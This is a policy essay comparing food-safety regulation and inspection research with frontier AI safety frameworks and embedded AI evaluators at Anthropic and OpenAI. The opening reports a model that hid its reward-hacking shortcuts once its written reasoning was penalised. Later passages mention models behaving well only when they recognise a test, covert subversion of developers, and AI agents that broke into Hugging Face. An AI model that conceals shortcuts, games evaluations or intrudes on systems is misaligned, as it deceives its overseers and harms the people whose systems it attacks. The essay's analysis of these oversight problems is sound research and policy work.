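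*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training accident that affected a method of monitoring models. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is cheating, for example by taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task. In one training run, Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall therefore did not show that the model was cheating less, though a regulator who saw only that figure might have concluded that the model had become more honest. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

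The National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF) recommends that the people who take readings in food plants be unbiased and report accurately, and that their instruments be calibrated. A plant can calibrate an oven thermometer against a more accurate one, but nobody yet has a second instrument that reliably shows what an AI model was trying to do.

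## Before-and-after studies of mandatory hazard plans

Laboratory work can show that three minutes at 121 °C makes a can of beans safe, but not that requiring thousands of companies to write hazard plans reduces illness, because some companies will write poor plans and others won't follow good ones. The United States made these plans, known as HACCP plans, compulsory for seafood in December 1997, for meat and poultry in stages between January 1998 and January 2000, and for juice between 2002 and 2004. Researchers have compared illness and contamination before and after those dates.

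### Making companies write their own rules

Food regulators adopted HACCP before anyone had a general theory of it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) supplied one in *Management-Based Regulation*, with food as a main example. They distinguish three ways a government can make hamburgers safer. Technology-based regulation prescribes the equipment or the steps. Performance-based regulation sets a required result, such as a maximum share of contaminated samples. Management-based regulation requires each company to study its own hazards, write a plan with controls it chooses and, usually, follow the plan.

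Coglianese and Lazer think mandatory hazard plans suit problems where companies differ too much to follow one set of methods and regulators can't cheaply measure the result. Both conditions hold for food. While writing its juice rule, the FDA noticed that no two processors had the same combination of fruit source, technique and building type. A company also knows its own machines and staff better than a visiting inspector does, but that knowledge helps it hide problems. A plant gains little by writing down a hazard that the inspector would never have spotted, especially if the hazard is expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer add that a regulator that cannot say what equipment or results to require will probably also struggle to define good management.

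In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and the computer scientist Crum (2025) argue that AI tools vary too much and change too fast for fixed rules. A ban on using race as an input, for example, would not stop a model from inferring race from zip codes. They would require developers to document what a system is for, list the ways it could fail, test it with attacks during training and monitor it after release. Regulators or outside auditors would review the records. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona, and they suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. They accept a few fixed rules, such as requiring chatbots to give out a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. They don't specify which systems need a plan, what the plan must contain or how closely people must supervise the system.

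Coglianese and Crum cite two results as evidence that such rules work. Toxic air pollution fell in states that made factories plan to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after HACCP. Their source for the second result is a study of fruit juice.

### Fruit juice

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used illness and outbreak data for 1998 to 2008 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They took the change in illnesses linked to juice after the rule and subtracted the change over the same years in a comparison group that the rule did not affect, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better reporting. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably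 with its costs.

*Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* (Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe, 2008) lists every fruit juice outbreak that health departments reported to the CDC. It is the best-controlled of the food studies, but the size of the effect is puzzling.

| Period | Outbreaks per year | Average cases per outbreak | Reported illnesses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
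| 1995–1998 | 2.0 | 24 | about 48 |
| 1999–2001 | 2.3 | 90 | about 210 |
| 2002–2005 | 1.5 | 91 | about 136 |

The last column is the product of their averages. Reported illnesses fell by about a third after the rule if the comparison starts in 1999, but nearly tripled if it starts in 1995. The CDC began asking states for reports more actively in 1998, which probably explains some of the earlier rise. Minor and Parrett's estimate of the reduction is more than twice the number of illnesses reported in an average year just before the rule. They counted products containing juice, whereas Vojdani and colleagues left out lemonade and punch. A difference-in-differences estimate can also exceed the starting figure if illness in the comparison group rose. The studies therefore provide better evidence that the rule helped than of how much it helped.

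FDA (2001) had projected a much larger reduction of at least 6,000 illnesses a year, out of an estimated 16,000 to 48,000. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, reported that the agency also forecast costs of $44 million to $58 million in the first year and $23 million a year after that, and benefits of $151 million a year, or roughly $25,000 per illness prevented. At that value, preventing 485 illnesses would be worth about $12 million, half the annual running cost. The rule's benefits would cover its running cost if each illness in the CDC data represents at least two real ones. That is likely, because most people with food poisoning never enter the statistics, although the unreported cases are also milder and cheaper.

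The six outbreaks after the rule took effect, which made 543 people ill, are more informative than the averages. Three of those people drank cider that campers had pressed for themselves, and 213 drank cider from an orchard that was exempt because it sold only to the public. Another 144 drank cider that the producer had treated with ozone, which investigators judged too weak, and 152 drank orange juice from a plant that had a validated plan but did not follow it. In one of the other two outbreaks, a school apparently contaminated the juice itself, and the cause of the last is unknown. Juice outside the rule therefore accounted for 40% of the illnesses, and the two producers that did not comply with it accounted for 55%.

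A company can also follow a bad plan. In 2000, 88 people caught *Salmonella* from orange juice made under a validated process. The plant cleaned the outside of the fruit instead of heating the juice, then sent the juice to another plant for bottling.

The juice rule also requires more than a plan. Companies must use a process that cuts the most relevant germ 100,000-fold, which they can do by pasteurising. None of the 12 outbreaks from 1995 to 2001 with information on treatment involved pasteurised juice. Minor and Parrett's result is therefore much stronger evidence for hazard plans with a numerical limit written into the law than for plans whose limits the company sets.

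### Seafood

The FDA's seafood rule comes closer to testing planning alone, and its results are poor. Coglianese and Lazer report that FDA inspectors visited each fish processor about once a year and checked one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still violated it.

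The FDA found cleaner plants after the rule but did not track bacteria in seafood, so the size of the rule's effect on contamination is unknown. The improvement could also have come from the inspections rather than the hazard plans. Canada, unlike the United States, required fish processors to get their plans approved in advance. Coglianese and Lazer attribute this difference mainly to funding, since Canada's regulator had more staff per plant.

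### Meat and poultry

Contamination fell after the 1996 meat and poultry rule. USDA compared samples taken before and after plants adopted HACCP and found that *Salmonella* had become 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. According to the CDC, infections with seven bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* reports that USDA economists credited HACCP with a 20% cut in foodborne illness by 2003.

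None of these comparisons has a control group, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. FSIS took the later samples to check individual plants, not to estimate a national average. The illness figures start in 1996, almost two years before any meat plant had to comply. The industry was also changing in response to a 1993 outbreak, in which undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. The chain adopted HACCP voluntarily, other fast-food companies improved their controls, and the FDA revised its cooking temperatures for restaurants.

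Weaknesses in the plans also make it hard to credit them with the decline in *Salmonella*. In 2000 and 2001, USDA reviewed the plans of 47 plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of those it inspects. It found significant violations in 44, including incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Inspectors were present every day, but they were trained to check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in two large inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas. *Salmonella* was falling in the meantime, so another part of the rule, most obviously the testing, may have caused much of the decline.

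### The *Salmonella* standard and Supreme Beef

USDA had attached a performance standard to the plans. For ground beef, for example, USDA tested sets of 53 samples, and a plant passed if no more than five contained *Salmonella*. The standard corresponded to the national average at the time, 7.5%. A plant at that average would pass about 80% of the time, and a plant with a rate of 20% would pass about 3% of the time. *Salmonella* on raw meat was common enough for 53 samples to separate bad plants from ordinary ones, though a set this small would miss a rare fault.

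Coglianese and Lazer explain why regulators combine testing with mandatory plans. Testing cannot replace plans, but requirements for plans tend to be vague, so a company can comply superficially and an inspector may not be able to prove it. The standard gave FSIS a way to judge a plant without first having to prove that its paperwork was inadequate.

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef it bought from slaughterhouses, failed three sets of *Salmonella* tests in 1998 and 1999, with 47% of samples positive in the first set. FSIS relied on the ban on meat prepared in insanitary conditions and moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. The company sued, and in December 2001 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in its favor in *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA*. The court held that the *Salmonella* standard measured, at least in part,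 bacteria already on the meat when it arrived, and so did not adequately measure conditions in the plant.

FSIS could go on testing, but it could no longer close a plant just for failing the tests. It used the results to decide which plants to examine more closely, and in 2008 it began publishing the names of poultry plants with poor results. It has tightened the standards since, notably for chicken parts in 2016. In August 2024 it proposed an enforceable standard, under which raw poultry would count as adulterated if it contained at least ten *Salmonella* cells per gram and any of the strains most dangerous to people. It withdrew the proposal in April 2025. It had already declared *Salmonella* an adulterant in one product, frozen breaded stuffed chicken, but in 2025 it postponed the tests that would enforce this. In January 2026 it held a public meeting to look for other approaches.

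The ruling matters for AI products built on another company's model. If a hospital's note-taking tool gives dangerous answers, the fault may have come from the model, just as the *Salmonella* may have come from the meat Supreme Beef bought. If a regulator tested only the tool, its maker would argue that the test measured someone else's work. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the standard into the statute and saying whom it binds.

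### Infection rates since 1997

If compulsory plans had sharply reduced food poisoning, national infection rates might show it. *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades* (Louis, Weller and colleagues, 2026) compiles the rates that the US government uses for its health targets, measured as laboratory-diagnosed infections per 100,000 people a year.

| Germ | 1997 | 2009 | 2016–2018 | 2024 |
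|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| *Campylobacter* | 24.6 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 20.6 (2023) |
| *Listeria* | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Toxin-producing *E. coli* | 2.1 (O157 only) | 1.0 (O157 only) | 4.6 | 5.7 |

Louis and colleagues warn against comparing decades because the counting method changed. In the *E. coli* row, the 2017 rate is 0.9 under the previous decade's method, but the 2016 to 2018 average is 4.6 under the new one. The new count includes infections found by faster tests that do not require growing the bacteria and that detect cases doctors used to miss. *Salmonella* infections could therefore have fallen since 2016 even if the measured rate stayed flat.

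The first two columns are more comparable, but they don't establish that enforceable standards reduced infections. In 1994 FSIS declared *E. coli* O157 an adulterant in ground beef, so it can act against any contaminated batch wherever the bacteria came from. Infections with that strain halved between 1997 and 2009, while infections with *Salmonella*, whose standard the court had weakened, rose by 10%. But *Campylobacter* infections also nearly halved, though the 1996 rule set no standard for it. *Salmonella* also reaches people through many foods that FSIS doesn't regulate, and the increase partly reflects large outbreaks from raw produce and peanut butter in 2008 and 2009.

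*Salmonella* infections were already falling before the rule, from 18 per 100,000 in 1987 to 13.6 in 1997, though the surveillance systems changed in between. The national rates neither confirm nor rule out a benefit of the size that USDA's economists claimed, but they make it implausible that HACCP solved the *Salmonella* problem.

### Costs and small producers

According to a USDA survey, the meat and poultry rule cost about $380 million a year between 1996 and 2000, plus $570 million in long-term investment. The later FDA rule that extended hazard plans to most other food plants costs about as much each year. FDA economists calculated that it would break even if it prevented about 17% of the related illnesses, or roughly 156,000 a year, but they did not predict how many it would prevent. The break-even figure is only slightly below the 20% reduction that USDA's economists had credited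 to HACCP.

Much of the expense is record-keeping. The FDA estimates that juice companies spend 461,426 hours a year on HACCP records, or about 220 full-time jobs, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Juice Safety Paperwork* (2026). The burden is heavier for small companies because a plan takes about as long to write for a thousand jars as for a million. For *One HACCP, Two Approaches*, Hyde, Hoflund and Pautz interviewed 32 food safety professionals in the EU and the US between 2010 and 2012. Large manufacturers supported compulsory HACCP, which suited systems they already had, while small firms complained about paperwork and caterers were unenthusiastic. Small farms also bear a heavier burden under a different American rule, which sets hygiene requirements for growing fresh produce. USDA Economic Research Service (2018) estimated that it would cost the largest farms 0.3% of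 their sales and the smallest 6.8%.

It is harder to tell whether HACCP closed small meat plants. Small slaughterhouses had been closing for decades as the industry consolidated, so a simple count of closures after 1998 would mostly measure that older trend. Governments usually exempt small producers or give them more time to comply, and the orchard whose cider made 213 people ill qualified for an exemption.

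### Frontier safety frameworks as hazard plans

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its strongest models. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and several governments have since made them compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois has adopted similar rules. In the EU, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet those duties.

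SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, secure the model and manage the risks of using it internally. The law itself defines the hazard as a catastrophic risk, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's general deadline is 72 hours.

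| | Who sets the limits | Who checks | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US meat and poultry plants | The plant, within federal rules | Federal inspectors, at least once per shift | Inspectors withdraw and production stops |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
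| EU, AI Act and code | The developer, for risks that the code names | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The developer sets the limits in all three AI regimes. The EU code comes closest to a critical limit, because signatories must define measurable tiers of risk and say which tier they will not accept. They must also send the AI Office a report on a model when they release it. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU can also order a model off the market. California cannot stop a release under SB 53, whereas FSIS can stop production at a meat plant the same day.

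*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules could be wrong, but waiting could leave people exposed. Under SB 53, the state therefore trusts companies to design their own controls and disclose the evidence, and has some power to verify it. The law is partly meant to collect evidence for later, stricter laws. Food regulators had that evidence when they began, since they knew that heat kills *Salmonella* and could count how many people it infected.

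A company can hardly write a hazard analysis without some idea of how likely each hazard is. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) doubts that such estimates are possible for some AI systems. EU meat inspectors can define risk by the presence of particular bacteria, but she argues that for some AI harms neither the probability nor the damage is calculable, so calling them risks wrongly suggests that they can be measured. Coglianese, however, argues in a short note on rare disasters in general that a duty to think about them may be useful even without good numbers, because companies tend to overlook events that hardly ever happen. Both points can hold for frontier AI, where a compulsory plan may make a company consider a disaster it would have ignored but still not show that its chosen limit is safe.

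### The first year of compulsory frameworks

An early dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a company's own limit. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and the group read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence the model could do so. A cannery cannot make this argument about a heating standard of three minutes at 121 °C, because the standard is specific. Under SB 53 a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by writing vague limits for itself.

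Ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi wrote that California still had to settle basic questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. She also wrote that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Most other governments are in a similar position or further behind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led assessment of 24 countries, found most of them stronger on institutions than on evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

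The most dangerous models may be ones that have not been released. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run their strongest models internally with fewer safeguards. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased model. SB 53 requires developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Narayan proposes that states exchange such confidential reports through a system that financial regulators already run.

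The best test so far of the quality of a framework's evidence is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

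USDA's review of 47 meat plants was similar in one respect, since the reviewers found most of the reasoning in the plans incomplete even though contamination was falling. But the meat industry's improvements do not make raw beef more dangerous each year, whereas Anthropic's models become more capable as the company improves them. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

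METR also saw material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from it that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A state official or journalist reading only the published report would have missed this. Federal inspectors can read essentially all of a meat plant's HACCP records, so food law does not depend on publication in the same way. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and has since given some METR staff access like that of its employees.

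Coglianese and Lazer's analysis of advance plan approval suggests that AI should be regulated more strictly than food. They favour early government involvement when it is unclear what a good plan looks like and when companies have reasons to treat planning as a formality. Their main argument against it is cost, because an agency overseeing thousands of plants cannot read every plan first. Only a handful of companies train models at the scale SB 53 covers, so a regulator could review every framework before it took effect. It would need staff who could judge a plan's design, as METR did. USDA's inspectors could not do this for meat plants, even with someone on site every day.

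## Trials and field studies of inspection

The federal inspectors who could not judge a meat plant's hazard plan were still there every day and could see whether workers followed it. FSIS has several thousand inspectors for fewer than 7,000 plants. The FDA oversees nearly 80% of the food supply, according to CIDRAP's *GAO to FDA*, but is required to inspect high-risk domestic plants only every three years and other domestic plants every five.

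### The FDA's missed targets

GAO reported in January 2025 that the FDA had not met these legal targets since fiscal year 2018. The Georgia Virtue's *FDA lags on food safety inspections due to COVID-19 backlog* reports about 17,000 high-risk domestic plants and 58,000 others. Inspecting them all on schedule would take roughly 17,300 visits a year. The FDA averaged 8,353 a year between 2018 and 2023, according to GAO's summary, and some of those were presumably repeat visits.

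The FDA neither inspected nor tried to inspect about 7% of the high-risk plants due for a visit in 2019, 40% in 2020 and 49% in 2021, Bloomberg Law reported. Food Processing's *GAO Releases a Critical Assessment of FDA's Ability to Inspect* (2025) presented the 49% as current, but it comes from the second year of the pandemic. FDA officials told GAO that they had too few investigators even before the pandemic, and in August 2024 they were still working through the backlog. The FDA falls much further short on foreign plants. In its best year it inspected 1,727 of them, about 9% of the target, which the agency calls "unrealistic and unachievable".

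GAO repeated the finding in a 2026 report on the same law. The FDA had planned to cut the money it gives states for food inspections by 30% in 2025, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *GAO and senators slam FDA food inspection shortfalls* (2025). GAO also found that the FDA has no goals or measures for whether its inspections make food safer, so it can't tell Congress how the missed inspections affected food safety.

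A rough calculation shows how much the interval between inspections could matter. If a plant breaks a hygiene rule on one day in ten, at random, an inspector who comes every working day will see a violation within two weeks on average, while one who comes every five years will take an average of fifty years. The real gap is smaller because some violations, such as a cracked floor, last much longer than a day. The calculation also doesn't account for whether the plant behaves better because it expects an inspector.

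### Visiting more often

Nobody has randomly assigned meat plants to go without inspectors. The trials come from restaurants, which local health departments inspect in large numbers.

In *Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance*, Newbold and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned high-risk premises in Hamilton, Ontario, to three, four or five inspections a year, with no other change in training or law. They found no statistically significant difference in compliance. An earlier, larger randomised study in Ottawa-Carleton also found that extra inspections did not make kitchens cleaner. However, some older, non-randomised work with small samples suggests that standards slip when inspectors come only once or twice a year and improve with up to four visits.

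These results are compatible if the benefit comes mostly from the first visit or two. For *The effects of inspection frequency and food handler education on restaurant inspection violations* (1995), Mathias, Sizto and colleagues had senior inspectors visit 30 randomly chosen restaurants in three Canadian provinces. Violation scores were worse only where more than 12 months had passed since the last inspection. Restaurants whose supervisors and food handlers had taken a food safety course also scored better. The sample was small, and the researchers did not control how long each restaurant had gone without an inspection.

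Judging by these trials, a regulator gains little by going from three visits a year to five. None of them tested the FDA's intervals of three or five years, so they don't show whether gaps that long are safe. They also measured violations rather than illness, and a kitchen with fewer violations does not necessarily make fewer people ill. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) found that Tennessee restaurants with outbreaks had scored about the same on average as those without. Inspectors most often cited problems such as dirty floors and walls, which seldom cause illness.

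### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

The Tennessee data also show how much a score depends on the inspector. Jones and colleagues had records of 167,574 inspections scored on a 100-point scale. Among the 190 inspectors who had done at least a hundred, the strictest gave an average score of 69 and the most lenient 92. Some inspectors may have covered worse restaurants, but county averages varied much less, from 75 to 88.

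*Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, describes a randomised trial with the health department of Seattle and King County, Washington. Half of the food inspectors, chosen at random, spent about four months making some of their visits in pairs. The two inspectors filled in the form separately, then compared notes and discussed where they had differed. They disagreed about 60% of the time, though they were looking at the same kitchen at the same time. The department used the disagreements to find the unclear items in its code and write guidance on them.

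Ho then compared some 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone. The inspectors in the peer review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the others, and they seemed to differ less from one another. The county made the practice permanent. Because participants were chosen at random, the study is the strongest evidence in the field that a regulator can improve its inspectors. Ho did not measure illness, so the study shows that peer review improved detection but not whether it made diners safer.

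An inspector's strictness also varies over the day. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibáñez and Toffel (2020) studied 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations at each successive stop of the day, and fewer still when a visit was likely to run past the end of the shift. They were stricter when they had just come from a bad kitchen. Ibáñez and Toffel estimated that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effect of a bad previous stop. Nobody randomised the schedules, but the comparison is fairly convincing because restaurants had no control over where the inspector had been earlier that day.

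### Announced visits

Reske and colleagues, in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, found that critical violations fell in restaurants that had received an announced inspection but not in those that hadn't. A manager who knows the date can clean up the day before, but the researchers suggest that an announced visit helps managers take control of safety themselves. The manager is present, has time to talk and can ask questions.

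An announced visit can therefore be useful for teaching but unreliable as a measurement. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* found that inspection results in Finnish food plants varied with whether the plant had notice. The researchers also found that a plant's last grade helped to predict its next one, and cited a restaurant study in which 6.2% of A grades were followed by a C or D at the next inspection, against 17.4% of B grades. They want agencies to use past grades when scheduling visits, which would cost less than visiting every plant more often.

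### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

A regulator can also let customers do some of the enforcing. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade to display near the entrance, with an A for a score of 90 or more. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene scores rose and that restaurants with good grades gained revenue. They also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that the grades had cut admissions by 20%. The paper became a standard example in arguments for disclosure policies.

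*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined whether restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles reduced foodborne illness, using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. The largest *Salmonella* outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so hospital admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high at the start of the comparison. As the outbreak faded, admissions fell faster there than in the rest of the state, which looked like an effect of the grades.

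The reanalysis included a placebo test that treated other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grading in 1998. None had changed its grading, but the method found the same "effect" there. Jin and Leslie's comparison was a difference-in-differences, like the one behind the estimate for the juice rule. It works only if both places would have followed the same trend without the policy, and Los Angeles and the rest of California would not have.

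Grades may still be useful even though the hospital result did not hold up. CDC's *Inspection Practices and Outbreak Rates* summarises two studies in which areas that made restaurants post their results on site, or that used letter grades, had fewer outbreaks. But health departments choose whether to adopt these policies, and those that do may be better run in other ways. Anyone proposing public safety grades for AI models would have to argue from correlations like these and from higher inspection scores, which inspectors themselves award.

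### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies have begun to admit inspectors of their own choosing. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with staff-like access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded assessors "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent.

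Anthropic announced its first team of independent evaluators on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed the company's risk reports. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, as Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic decides whether something falls into a category, but METR may say publicly whether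 it thinks a redaction was justified.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

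Readers have to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy.

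### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman similarly promised employee-like access at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined task. The terms of these agreements vary considerably.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limit on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
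| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Internal tools and staff, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | Cannot use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
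| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model in training, its test runs and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

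Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told the team, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of partners, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

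Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access during the six-week pilot "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

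Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are a separate worry. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and office space, and METR received only free use of Anthropic's models for the August-to-October assessment. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will also test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Food companies have long paid private auditors, some of whom gave good marks to plants that caused outbreaks soon after.

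### Inspectors without a list of violations

Restaurant inspectors disagree 60% of the time even with a code that lists every violation, and AI evaluators have no such code. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. She argues that companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

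*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo, 2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluator try to confirm or refute each one. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this pattern. The claims include that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted subversion in internal use. Food inspectors similarly check a company against its own hazard plan, and both methods have the same weakness, because a company can leave out a claim it would fail.

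Consistency between inspectors is easier to study. METR will have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI by early 2027, so a single organisation will be able to compare the two. In King County, Ho had two inspectors judge the same kitchen separately, but nobody has yet run a similar study for AI. Two teams could examine the same training run without conferring, which would show the companies how much a verdict depends on the team. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has complained that evaluators' methods differ too much for their results to be compared, EconoTimes reported.

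Embedding evaluators inside a company helps most with surprise, because they can read records of a model's ordinary work instead of staging a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, as kitchen staff may when they know the date of an inspection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. But OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment in advance, so its staff know roughly where the assessors will look.

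No assessor at either company can stop a training run or a release, whereas an FSIS inspector can stop production without persuading the meat packer's board. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it examines, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The October terms appeared later and did not change the last point. Transluce comes closest to influencing a decision, because it will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has had the power to delay a launch since 2024.

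### Proposals for government examiners

The bank supervisors whom Amodei cited have legal powers that METR lacks. Federal examiners work full time inside the largest American banks and have a statutory right to see the banks' records. Their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, but the examination reports stay confidential. METR can publish its findings but cannot give orders. A government examiner of AI companies with the same powers and confidentiality rules as bank supervisors might make a company safer without telling the public much about it.

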